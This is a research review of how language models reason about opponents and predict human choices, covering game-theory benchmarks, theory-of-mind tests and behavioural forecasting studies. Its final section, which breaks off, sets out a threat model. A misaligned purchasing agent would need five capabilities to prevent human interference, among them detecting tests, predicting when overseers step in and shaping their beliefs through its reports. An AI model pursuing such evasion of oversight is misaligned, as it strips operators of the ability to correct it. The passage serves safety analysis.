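| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.08 |

In the chat condition, the player first discussed the game with an adviser, which was another copy of the same model. The discussion lowered the fitted level of every model except DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues suspect that cooperative models took their adviser's suggestions and played more cooperatively. If so, the drop may not mean that they thought less deeply. Cooperating is never the best response in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, so the fit treats a player who cooperates on purpose as one who picks at random.

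Memory, a record of the earlier rounds given to each player, raised every model's reasoning level. But a model that notices its opponent nearly always picks A, and responds to that, will appear to reason one level deeper than the opponent even if it only counted the opponent's past moves.

Each model's reasoning level barely changed across opponents, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that their measure is robust. It could equally be a sign of poor opponent modeling, since a good player would adjust its depth to the opponent. CHBench also doesn't test extended thinking, since the prompts told the models to reply with only a number, and the chat with an adviser limited each message to 50 words.

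### Stated depth and played depth

Many games can't reveal how deeply a player reasons. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 all defect. When two people divide a pile of goods, a level-0 player might claim some of them, a level-1 player then claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same goods as the level-0 player. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses four games built so that each level has its own best action, up to at least level 9.

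In one game, Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle and each asks for between 1 and 20 points. They receive what they ask for, plus 10 points for asking exactly 3 less than the neighbor on their left, or 3 points for asking exactly 7 more than the neighbor on their right. A level-0 player asks for the maximum, 20. A level-1 player asks for 17 and gets 27 points. Levels 2 and 3 ask for 14 and 11. Undercutting 11 would earn only 8 + 10 = 18 points, so a level-4 player asks for 18 and gets 18 + 3 = 21. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A model can't produce this sequence by subtracting 3 each time, and is unlikely to have seen it in training.

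Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, with reasoning enabled where supported. In one condition, they told the model its opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level from them. Claude Opus 4.8 read each chain of thought, without seeing the target level or the final move, and extracted the opponent's move that the tested model predicted. A model that predicts a level-4 move has a stated depth of 5, and the number it submits gives its played depth.

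When the models knew the opponent's level, all four played at almost exactly the depth they stated, across the range from 1 to 10. Qwen and DeepSeek stayed close to the required depth, while Gemma began to fall behind at depths 9 and 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently one level short beyond depth 4, in both its reasoning and its moves. The table gives the share of moves at exactly the right level, first when the model was told the opponent's level and then when it had to infer it.

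| Told / inferred (%) | Modified 11–20 | Ring 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 86.0 / 64.4 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 71.1 / 65.6 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 |

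Sonnet's individual steps were nearly always right, but its chains of reasoning were one step too short. Models in *Beyond Belief Nesting* similarly often gave the answer to a question with fewer layers. Sonnet's shortfall doesn't look like a limit on depth, because it was one level at both depth 5 and depth 10. The shortfall began around where the prompts switched from describing the opponent's sophistication in words to giving a level number, so Sonnet may simply have counted levels differently. Sonnet also did much better on the modified 11–20 game when it had to infer the level, 81% against 49%, which is hard to explain if it couldn't reason deeply enough.

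The scores for inferred levels look like a collapse in two of the games, but in the Nash demand game the scoring is at least partly responsible. Players there demand between 1 and 20 points. If two demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. If not, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A level-1 opponent's best demand is 19, and the scoring key expects a level-2 player to respond with 18. But Zhang and Sarkar added noise to the past moves. By their formula, even at the lowest noise setting, only 41% of a level-1 opponent's past demands would be 19, and most of the others would be between 14 and 18. The average payoffs against that opponent are

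demand 18: 0.8 × 18 × 0.41 ≈ 5.9
demand 15: 0.8 × 15 × 0.88 ≈ 10.5,

where 0.41 and 0.88 are the chances that the opponent demands more. A model that responded sensibly to the record would demand about 15, and the key would mark it wrong. In the modified 11–20 game, the same noise setting leaves 96% of a level-1 opponent's moves identical, and there the models scored between 80% and 91%. So the models may be considerably better at learning from an opponent's record than the lowest scores suggest.

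This doesn't explain some failures. In the inferred condition, the depth the models stated differed from the depth they played at both ends of the range. Against a level-0 opponent, the models identified its move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. When the correct depth was 10, they identified the opponent almost exactly but submitted the level-0 move in 64 of 80 trials.

Zhang and Sarkar also recorded how often the chain of thought mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Every model was more accurate in trials with such a remark. Qwen, for example, scored 29.6% with it and 12.4% without. This doesn't show that the remark improved the answer, since some games may make both the remark and a correct move more likely. Sonnet made such remarks in only 6% of trials and DeepSeek in 66%, but combining the figures shows that Sonnet's overall accuracy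 was slightly higher, at about 21% compared with about 18%.

### Estimating an opponent's level over many rounds

In a repeated game, a player can revise its estimate of the opponent after every move. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied this with rock-paper-scissors. People and models played 40 rounds against computer opponents that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. To interpret the choices, the researchers used a model called CHASE, in which a player holds a probability for each possible level and updates it by Bayes' rule:

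new belief in level k ∝ old belief in level k × chance that a level-k opponent makes the observed move.

Suppose a player starts by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each of three levels, and the opponent makes a move that a level-1 player would make 60% of the time and players at the other two levels would make 20% of the time. The probability assigned to level 1 rises to 0.60, and to 0.82 after a second such move. The player then predicts the opponent's next move by weighting each level's likely choice by these probabilities, and responds to that prediction. CHASE also has a parameter for how strongly a player reacts to new evidence, which the researchers estimated from each participant's choices.

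GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, did better than people and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model against every kind of opponent. As opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better, people did slightly worse, and DeepSeek's model did much worse. GPT-5's choices fit those of a player reasoning exactly one level above the opponent, whether the opponent was at level 0, 1 or 2. The choices of people and DeepSeek's model fit this pattern clearly against level 0, partly against level 1, and not against level 2.

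That is good evidence that GPT-5 adapted to its opponents, but the comparison with people was uneven because GPT-5 always had the last ten rounds in its prompt, while people had no record and three seconds to choose. The beliefs are inferred from moves, not stated. A different model of strategic thinking also described GPT-5's play better than CHASE once the researchers penalized models for complexity. Participants who adapted to the right level more often did not score significantly higher. Because GPT-5 and DeepSeek differ in size and training, the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of thinking.

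The researchers' other game, the inspection game, distinguishes winning from predicting more clearly. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The models played the employee against a program that learned from their choices over 150 rounds. Some models also played with a prompt that made them predict the employer's move before choosing.

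| | Payoff per round, ordinary prompt | Payoff per round, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not recorded |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not recorded |

All three models earned much more when they had to predict the employer's move first, but only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half although its predictions were worse than chance. The prompt probably helped by making the models less predictable. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds, so an employer that learned from experience could inspect almost every time. With the prediction prompt, it worked in 40% of rounds and often switched, so the employer could no longer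 exploit it.

Without being told to consider the opponent, GPT-5 did about as well as people in this game. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, did equally well when a short instruction told it to do so. The instruction therefore achieved about as much here as reasoning training, which fits the reliability view.

### The same model before and after thinking

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compares a single model's choices before and after thinking. The model, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator earned none. The model was shown the last ten rounds and was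 told that there was a 70% chance of another round.

To find out what the model would have done without thinking, the researchers closed its thinking block before the first sentence and recorded the probability it gave each multiple-choice answer. They recorded the probabilities again after the full chain of thought. The opponents followed five fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move, and the grim strategy, which cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects.

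| Opponent | Correctly identified, before → after thinking | Probability of the best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Against the opponent that always cooperates, thinking helped the model recognize its opponent, and it then played accordingly. Against the random and grim opponents, it chose the best move nearly nine times in ten, even though it usually misidentified them. Thinking had made it much more likely to defect, which happened to be the best move. The grim result is less impressive than it looks, because defecting is the best move only after the model has made the mistake of provoking the punishment earlier in the game.

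Tit-for-tat is the only opponent against which cooperating is always best, and thinking halved the model's chance of cooperating with it. With a 70% chance of each further round, permanent cooperation scores an average of 3/0.3 = 10 points and permanent defection 5 + 0.7/0.3 ≈ 7.3. Cooperating is still better after a run of mutual defection. The model would get nothing in the next round but an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points after that, compared with 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 for continuing to defect.

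In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. The non-transfer view predicts this pattern when a model keeps reconsidering without a way to check. Some errors, though, came from missing information rather than faulty inference. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record of tit-for-tat is identical to that of an opponent who always defects. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once and losing one point but, like o3 in MindGames, it did not seek the information it lacked.

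This comparison isolates the effect of thinking unusually well, since the weights and the game record were the same before and after thinking. But the model is small, its design dates from early 2025, and it doesn't normally answer with an empty thinking block. Larger models may not have the same bias toward defection.

### Predicting the opponent and using the prediction

A poor move can come from a wrong prediction or from a bad response to a good one. If a is the best move against what the opponent really does, b the best move given the player's prediction, and c the move the player makes, then the payoff lost is

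u(a) − u(c) = [u(a) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(c)],

where u is the payoff against the real opponent. The first bracket is the cost of predicting badly and the second is the cost of calculating badly.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured both how well models estimate an opponent's strategy and how well they calculate a move from that estimate. They studied three open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in repeated two-player games against opponents who chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activity just before it chose a move. Acting on that estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own move in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have recovered 96% of the lost payoff, so almost all of the loss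 came from failing to calculate a good move from the estimate.

A probe can find information that the model can't use, so the probe's estimate isn't necessarily what the model "believes". But the same gap appeared when the researchers asked the models directly what they expected the opponent to do. Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' moves but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The prompt asked for a single letter, so the models couldn't compare payoffs in writing. A chain of thought could include that comparison, and the near-perfect steps in Zhang and Sarkar's games suggest that reasoning models do make it.

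The balance can be different in more complicated games. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at the same time. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests how well models predict the way the next board would change if one player had given different orders. Models fine-tuned for the task became much more accurate when they could see everyone else's orders, so much of their difficulty came from not knowing what the others would do. Models that were only prompted showed no comparable gain. They may have struggled to work out the orders' consequences. If so, a better forecast of the other players would not have helped them much.

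Sobotka and colleagues found another problem in longer games, where the models increasingly underreacted to new evidence. They compared each change in a model's internal estimate with the change that Bayes' rule would require. The two correlated well at first, but by the tenth round of the repeated games the correlation had fallen to less than half its starting value. In a simplified form of poker, it fell that far within three turns.

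### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded both forecasts and results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear strike. Payne assigned each option a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models did not see.

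| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Average direction of error | 6 too high | 43 too low | 55 too high |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

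The better forecasters won more often. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 6 and Gemini 4. But a model with even odds in each game would win at least 8 of 12 about 19% of the time, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

Comparing games with and without deadlines reveals more about why models won. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. Its average action rose from 78 on Payne's scale, roughly a major conventional offensive, to 200, in the range of nuclear posturing. Payne notes that its forecasting errors mattered less once it behaved more aggressively. It is unclear whether its forecasts also improved, because Payne's main text attributes the average errors to the games without deadlines, while the appendix attributes the same figures to the whole tournament. The change in its actions alone could account for the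 wins.

The forecast scores are also hard to compare. Most conventional options are 10 points apart, while the gaps between nuclear ones are often more than 100, so a forecast that is wrong by one step produces a much larger error late in a crisis. A model that predicted artillery exchanges (60) when its opponent launched an all-out conventional war (100) would count as accurate to within 50 points. The models also faced different opponents. In one 40-turn game, GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself and both sides held back, which probably made forecasting easy.

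The worst misjudgments came as deadlines approached. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed to carry out its threats, and it forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accident rule then escalated to full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Claude was close to victory, with one turn left after the current one, when it read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. It lost when GPT-5.2 suddenly escalated.

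In each case, the forecaster had an accurate record of GPT-5.2's past behavior and expected that behavior to continue. But the deadline had changed GPT-5.2's incentives, because holding back now meant certain defeat. To foresee the change, the forecaster needed to consider how a cautious opponent would respond to those new incentives, rather than calculate its own payoffs further.

Payne did not vary how much the models thought, and all three had to write an assessment and a forecast before acting. The tournament therefore shows that models can reason at length about an opponent and still miss a change in its behavior, but it does not show whether more thinking would help them miss fewer changes.

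## Predicting what people would do under changed conditions

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the models forecast worst when a deadline changed the opponent's incentives. Changed conditions make people harder to predict too. Knowing what similar people usually do is often enough to forecast what someone will do next, but to forecast what they would do if someone told them something, paid them differently or watched them, a model has to work out how the change would affect their choice. Extended thinking seems to help with this when the text spells out what a person believes and wants. It has done little to improve forecasts of real people's choices, and there is hardly any evidence on real people whose circumstances change.

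### Why a record of behavior is not enough

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, describe a shopper, Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are moldy. Shoppers who carry a can to the cashier nearly always pay for it, so a predictor that knows only this can forecast that Mary will pay. Now suppose that something changes:

- **The cashier tells her about the mold.** She no longer wants the can.
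- **The store offers $20 for every spoiled product that a customer reports.** She still pays, because she doesn't know she is holding one.
- **The store does both.** She reports the can and collects the money.
- **A guard watches her.** She still pays, because she has nothing to hide, although the same guard might stop a shoplifter.

A predictor that had learned only that rewards make people report more would get the second case wrong. To get all four right, it needs a causal model in which Mary pays because she wants chips and believes the can holds good ones. It can then change one belief or incentive, keep everything else the same, and work out what she would do.

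*SimpleToM* has 1,147 such stories. Each comes with questions about whether the character knows the hidden fact, what they will do next, and whether that action was reasonable. The second question has two options: what Mary would do if she didn't know about the mold, and what she would do if she did. GPT-3.5 chose correctly only 7.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so it mostly answered as if the characters knew the hidden fact. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 all scored above 95% on what the characters knew, but at least 30 percentage points lower on what they would do.

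OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, scoring 84.1% on behavior, which Gu and colleagues link to its built-in reasoning. But GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so reasoning training doesn't reliably close the gap. *DialToM* (2026) tested 14 models and found that all of them had a similar gap between inferring speakers' mental states and forecasting where their conversation would go. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, and largest for DeepSeek-V3, which is not one, but these models also differ in many other ways.

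*SimpleToM* uses the action a character would take if they knew the hidden fact only as a wrong answer. A model that always assumed Mary knew about the mold would fail the test, but it would correctly predict what she would do after the cashier told her. Asking what the character would do both with and without that knowledge in each story would show whether a model changes its prediction accordingly.

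### Testing for a single model of the mind

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues looked more directly for a causal model in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026). In their first setting, ContainerWorld, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes is in each container, and which fruits he likes, and asks which container he would open. The researchers used all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences.

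Jason should open the box unless he thinks that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds some he likes. The real contents shouldn't affect the prediction, since he can't see them. A second setting, MovieWorld, has the same structure, with film genres instead of fruits. A visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90.

The researchers tested for three properties:

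- **Coherence.** The model should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically. GPT-4o passed this test. Its predictions in both settings agreed best with a rule-based model that used all three.
- **Abstraction.** The same reasoning should apply in both settings. GPT-4o's predictions of actions in one setting had a correlation of only 0.48 with the matching predictions in the other. For inferences in the opposite direction, from actions to mental states, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.
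- **Consistency.** Predictions and inferences should fit together. Suppose a model predicts that Jason, who likes only apples, would walk to the basket only if he thought the box held nothing but oranges. On seeing him walk there, it should infer that he thinks so. GPT-4o fell short in both settings, even on a lenient test that accepted any inferred mental state from which the model would have predicted the action.

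Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind. The correlation of 0.48 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The nearer option is right for 23 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, and when the right answer varies so little, a few mistakes lower the correlation a lot. A model that chose correctly 90% of the time in each setting, with unrelated errors, would produce a correlation of about 0.47. Even 90% accuracy wouldn't be impressive, though, because always choosing the nearer option would be right 85% of the time.

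The result for desires is worse, though some of those questions have no definite answer. For example, if Jason opens the nearby box believing it holds both fruits, he may like either one. The consistency test is the most informative of the three because it compares the model's answers only with each other, so it doesn't penalize a theory of mind that differs from the human one.

GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and the researchers read its predictions from its next-word probabilities, so it could not work anything out in writing first. They ran the test in November 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat on a reasoning model. Such a model could write out Jason's options and compare them, which would probably improve its predictions in both settings. It is harder to guess whether its inferences would then agree with its predictions, because it would answer the two kinds of question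 in separate chains of thought.

### Counterfactual questions about films

Wei, Ni and colleagues report much better results on counterfactual questions in *MovieGraph-ToM*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. The benchmark has about 65,600 questions on 30 films. For each question, a model gets part of the script and, if needed, up to five still images. The questions form trees, in which each follow-up depends on the previous answer.

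On the first pass, the model follows the path set by its own answers. On the second, it answers the questions on the branches it missed, each introduced by a premise such as "Assuming the previous answer was X". For example, if a model answered that a woman hid a letter to protect her brother, it might then have to predict what she is likely to do next, assuming she hid the letter out of fear.

The ten models scored between 0.83 and 0.92 on these questions. They differed far more on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, where accuracy ranged from 27% to 71%. Wei and colleagues take the similar scores on the first set as a sign that models can reason logically without depending on memorized facts.

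These counterfactuals are easier than the ones about Mary. They give the model a different account of events and ask it to continue from there. Nobody in the film learns anything new or faces a new incentive, so the model doesn't have to work out how a change would affect someone's choice. Some of the premises are true, because the branches a model missed include those that follow from correct answers. The scores therefore show that models can accept a premise and reason from it, which is only the first step in predicting how a person would respond to a change.

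The scores are also weak evidence about the effect of extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored highest at 0.92, but GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.89. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have had an advantage, because the researchers built the questions from character and event data it had proposed.

### Expecting people to be too rational

Many people choose $45 for certain over an even chance of $100, although the gamble is worth more on average (0.5 × $100 = $50). A predictor that only compares expected values therefore forecasts that people will gamble. A predictor that accounts for risk aversion might value each amount by its square root. The sure amount is then worth √45 ≈ 6.7 and the gamble 0.5 × √100 = 5, so it forecasts that people will take the $45.

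If the sure amount fell to $30, the first predictor would still forecast the gamble and the second would still forecast the sure money. The first puts the amount needed to get someone to give up the gamble at more than $50, and the second at just over $25. A wrong assumption about how people choose can therefore cause a large error in predicting how they would respond to a different incentive.

Liu, Geng and colleagues measured this error in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025, first version 2024). They asked ordinary models, either directly or with a prompted chain of thought, to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems like this one, each answered by at least 15 people. The table gives each model's correlation with people's actual choices, its mean squared error, and its correlation with a rule that always picks the higher expected value.

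| Direct → chain of thought | Correlation with people | Squared error | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.28 → 0.94 |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the expected-value rule almost perfectly, but their actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule.

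Writing out the reasoning made the models better at telling which problems drew more people to a given option. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo seems to have sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. But written reasoning also made the forecasts all-or-nothing. In a trial on 1,000 problems, repeated runs with a chain of thought always gave the same answer. This can increase the error. If 60% of people take the $45, forecasting that everyone will take it gives a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for forecasting an even split. GPT-4o's error still fell, probably because its direct forecasts were all-or-nothing too. The researchers ran GPT-4o once per problem in both conditions, but averaged the other models' direct answers over many runs.

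When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its forecasts were less rational than its forecasts for people and closer to people's actual choices. Its forecasts for people therefore seem to come from an assumption that people choose more rationally than they do, and a different prompt can weaken that assumption.

People make the same assumption about each other. In a second experiment, the models inferred someone's preferences from their choices. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences. A theory-of-mind test that uses people's judgments as its answer key could therefore reward a model for making the same error people make.

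One possible cause is that a model predicts what others will choose partly by working out what it would choose itself. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that thinking models followed the axioms of rational choice more often than non-thinking models did, across several model families. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. If models project their own choices onto people, thinking could make their predictions worse even as it improves their decisions.

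### The same models with more thinking

The best controlled comparison comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other human responses, and asked models to state what percentage of a group chose each answer. The score for a question is essentially

S = 100 × (1 − d/d₀),

where d is the distance between the forecast and people's real answers, and d₀ is the same distance for a forecast that splits people evenly among the options. Suppose 70% of people take the $45. An even split is off by 0.20. A forecast of 62% is off by 0.08 and scores 60, but a forecast of 100% is off by 0.30 and scores −50.

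*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) made a similar comparison on a related skill, inferring what users want but don't say. The table gives both sets of scores.

| Model and change | Test | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → 4,000-token budget | *SimBench* | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| o4-mini, low → high effort | *SimBench* | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1, direct → chain of thought | *SimBench* | 34.6 | 33.1 |
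| DeepSeek-V3, direct → chain of thought | *SimBench* | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5, standard → high thinking | *Implicit Intelligence* | 44.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.2, standard → high thinking | *Implicit Intelligence* | 33.7 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.2-pro, standard → high thinking | *Implicit Intelligence* | 48.3 | 47.3 |

Four of the seven scores fell and three rose, and only one changed by more than 1.5 points. This is the pattern to expect if thinking makes no difference on average. It goes against the ability view, under which thinking should improve forecasts of real people.

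Hu and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought makes models reason too rationally about questions that people often answer by rule of thumb. This explanation fits the earlier results on gambles, but the study's overall scores can't confirm it because they average over both surveys and choices. The models also had to state percentages, which discouraged the all-or-nothing forecasts that caused most of the harm in the earlier study, so asking for percentages may be a simple way to avoid some of it.

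A further test involved forecasting how a particular group, such as very religious people, would answer the same questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.1 points lower on this test than when it forecast the general population's answers. With thinking on, the gap was 4.6 points, so thinking didn't help it adjust to a different group. The test changes who is answering but not their circumstances, so it isn't quite a counterfactual test.

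### Newer models and real players

Evidence on current models is less controlled. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models, all at their default settings, on records of real people playing economic games and answering a personality survey. GPT-4.1 was the strongest GPT model without reasoning training, so it is a useful comparison with its successors.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
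|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, player's next move (0–100 scale) | 18.1 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
| Average error, same player in a new game | 27.1 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| Survey answers predicted from the person's other answers | 46.4% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| Economics contest problems solved | 78.4% | 95.6% | 94.8% | 95.2% |

The newer GPT models were much better at economics problems but worse at predicting what a player would do next. In games of guessing two-thirds of the average against recorded human players, GPT-4.1 won 17% of the time and the newer GPT models won between 8% and 11%, perhaps because the newer models reasoned more levels deep than the people did. Claude Opus 5 did well on all four measures in the table, so a model can be strong at reasoning and still predict people well.

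The task in the second row is the closest to prediction under changed conditions, because the model sees what a person did in some games and predicts their first move in another. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on this task, but no model did well. The best of the 20 models, a small one fine-tuned on survey experiments, was off by 24.8 points on average.

Most models' answers also varied less than people's. Huang and colleagues found that the answers of six leading general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's. The figure was 93% for Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, but Centaur was much worse at predicting individuals. *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (Andric, 2026) describes an extreme case. In a simulated negotiation over cuts to electricity use, DeepSeek with reasoning turned on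 made varied moves and usually offered concessions, but all 15 runs ended with the authority imposing a decision. Such a simulation would be little help in estimating how often real negotiators might reach agreement.

*S1CogBench* (2026) also found that the models that perform a task best don't always predict people best. In a task about which hidden payoffs to reveal before choosing a path, a Qwen model earned more than the other open models but predicted people's choices worse than a uniform guess. People had to pay for each payoff they revealed, whereas the model could reveal them for free, so the strategy that worked well for the model did not predict what people did.

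### Where thinking helps

Thinking has helped more with predictions that a model can calculate from the information it has. The clearest recent example is about machine learning experiments, not people. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) measured how much of the variation in experimental results the models' forecasts explained. Between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, the share rose from 35% to 49% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 28% to 38% for GPT-6 Astra, but it hardly changed for two weaker models. Most of the studies of human choices used older models, so more thinking might now help there too, but no one seems to have checked.

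Some predictions about people also depend largely on calculation. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) asked people and models to judge the likely payoffs in 121 unfamiliar games. The reasoning model o1 came closer than ordinary language models to both people's judgments and the game-theoretic answers. People were trying to work out the right answer, so a model that reasoned better could also match them better. But with the $45 offer, better arithmetic moves the forecast further from what many people do.

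In other cases, the useful information is about the particular person. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) forecast how likely people were to buy a product. Adding the reasons people gave reduced the average error from 0.86 to 0.63. A model that only thinks longer has to guess those reasons. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) found that model-written reasons can also help when they accompany real behavior in training. Removing them from the training records of online shoppers made most models worse at predicting a shopper's next action. Reasoning may therefore be more useful once a model has learned from what people did, as reinforcement learning on social questions also suggested.

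None of these studies tests whether thinking helps a model predict the effect of telling people something, paying them differently or watching them. That effect is the difference between two forecasts:

effect = share who act with the change − share who act without it.

A model can forecast people's behavior fairly accurately under each of two conditions and still misjudge how much the behavior changes between them. Suppose 30% of people report a fault normally and 40% do when someone is watching. A model that forecasts 35% in both cases is off by only 5 points each time but misses the effect entirely. One that forecasts 50% and 60% is off by 20 points each time but gets the 10-point effect exactly right. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) raises this objection to judging simulations by how lifelike their answers are. The objection applies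 to *SimBench* and *BehaviorBench*, which score how close forecasts come to people's actual answers.

A better test would use randomized experiments whose results came out after a model's training ended. The model would forecast the outcomes of the treatment and control groups at several thinking budgets, and researchers would score only the difference between the two forecasts. Without such a test, there is no good evidence on whether thinking makes a model better at predicting how real people would respond to a change.

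## When models could foresee and prevent human interference

To prevent human interference, a model would have to predict how people would respond to information they don't yet have. Researchers have hardly tested this ability. They have better evidence on other skills the model would need, especially completing long tasks. Forecasters often extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks models can complete, but task length is relevant to only one of the five things a model would need to prevent interference.

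### Five requirements

Take again the agent that handles a company's purchasing and pursues an aim its operators would reject. To act before anyone orders it to stop, it would need to do five things:

1. **Know its situation.** It has to recognize that people can correct or retrain it, and whether it is in real use or in a test.
2. **Predict when its overseers would step in.** This is a counterfactual prediction about what they would do if they learned something new.
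3. **Predict how each action would change their beliefs.** A shorter report than usual might reassure one reader and make another curious.
4. **Carry out a long plan.** It has to keep to the plan through days of ordinary work and recover from mistakes.
5. **Have a goal that makes the effort worthwhile.** Without one, it has no reason to use the other four.

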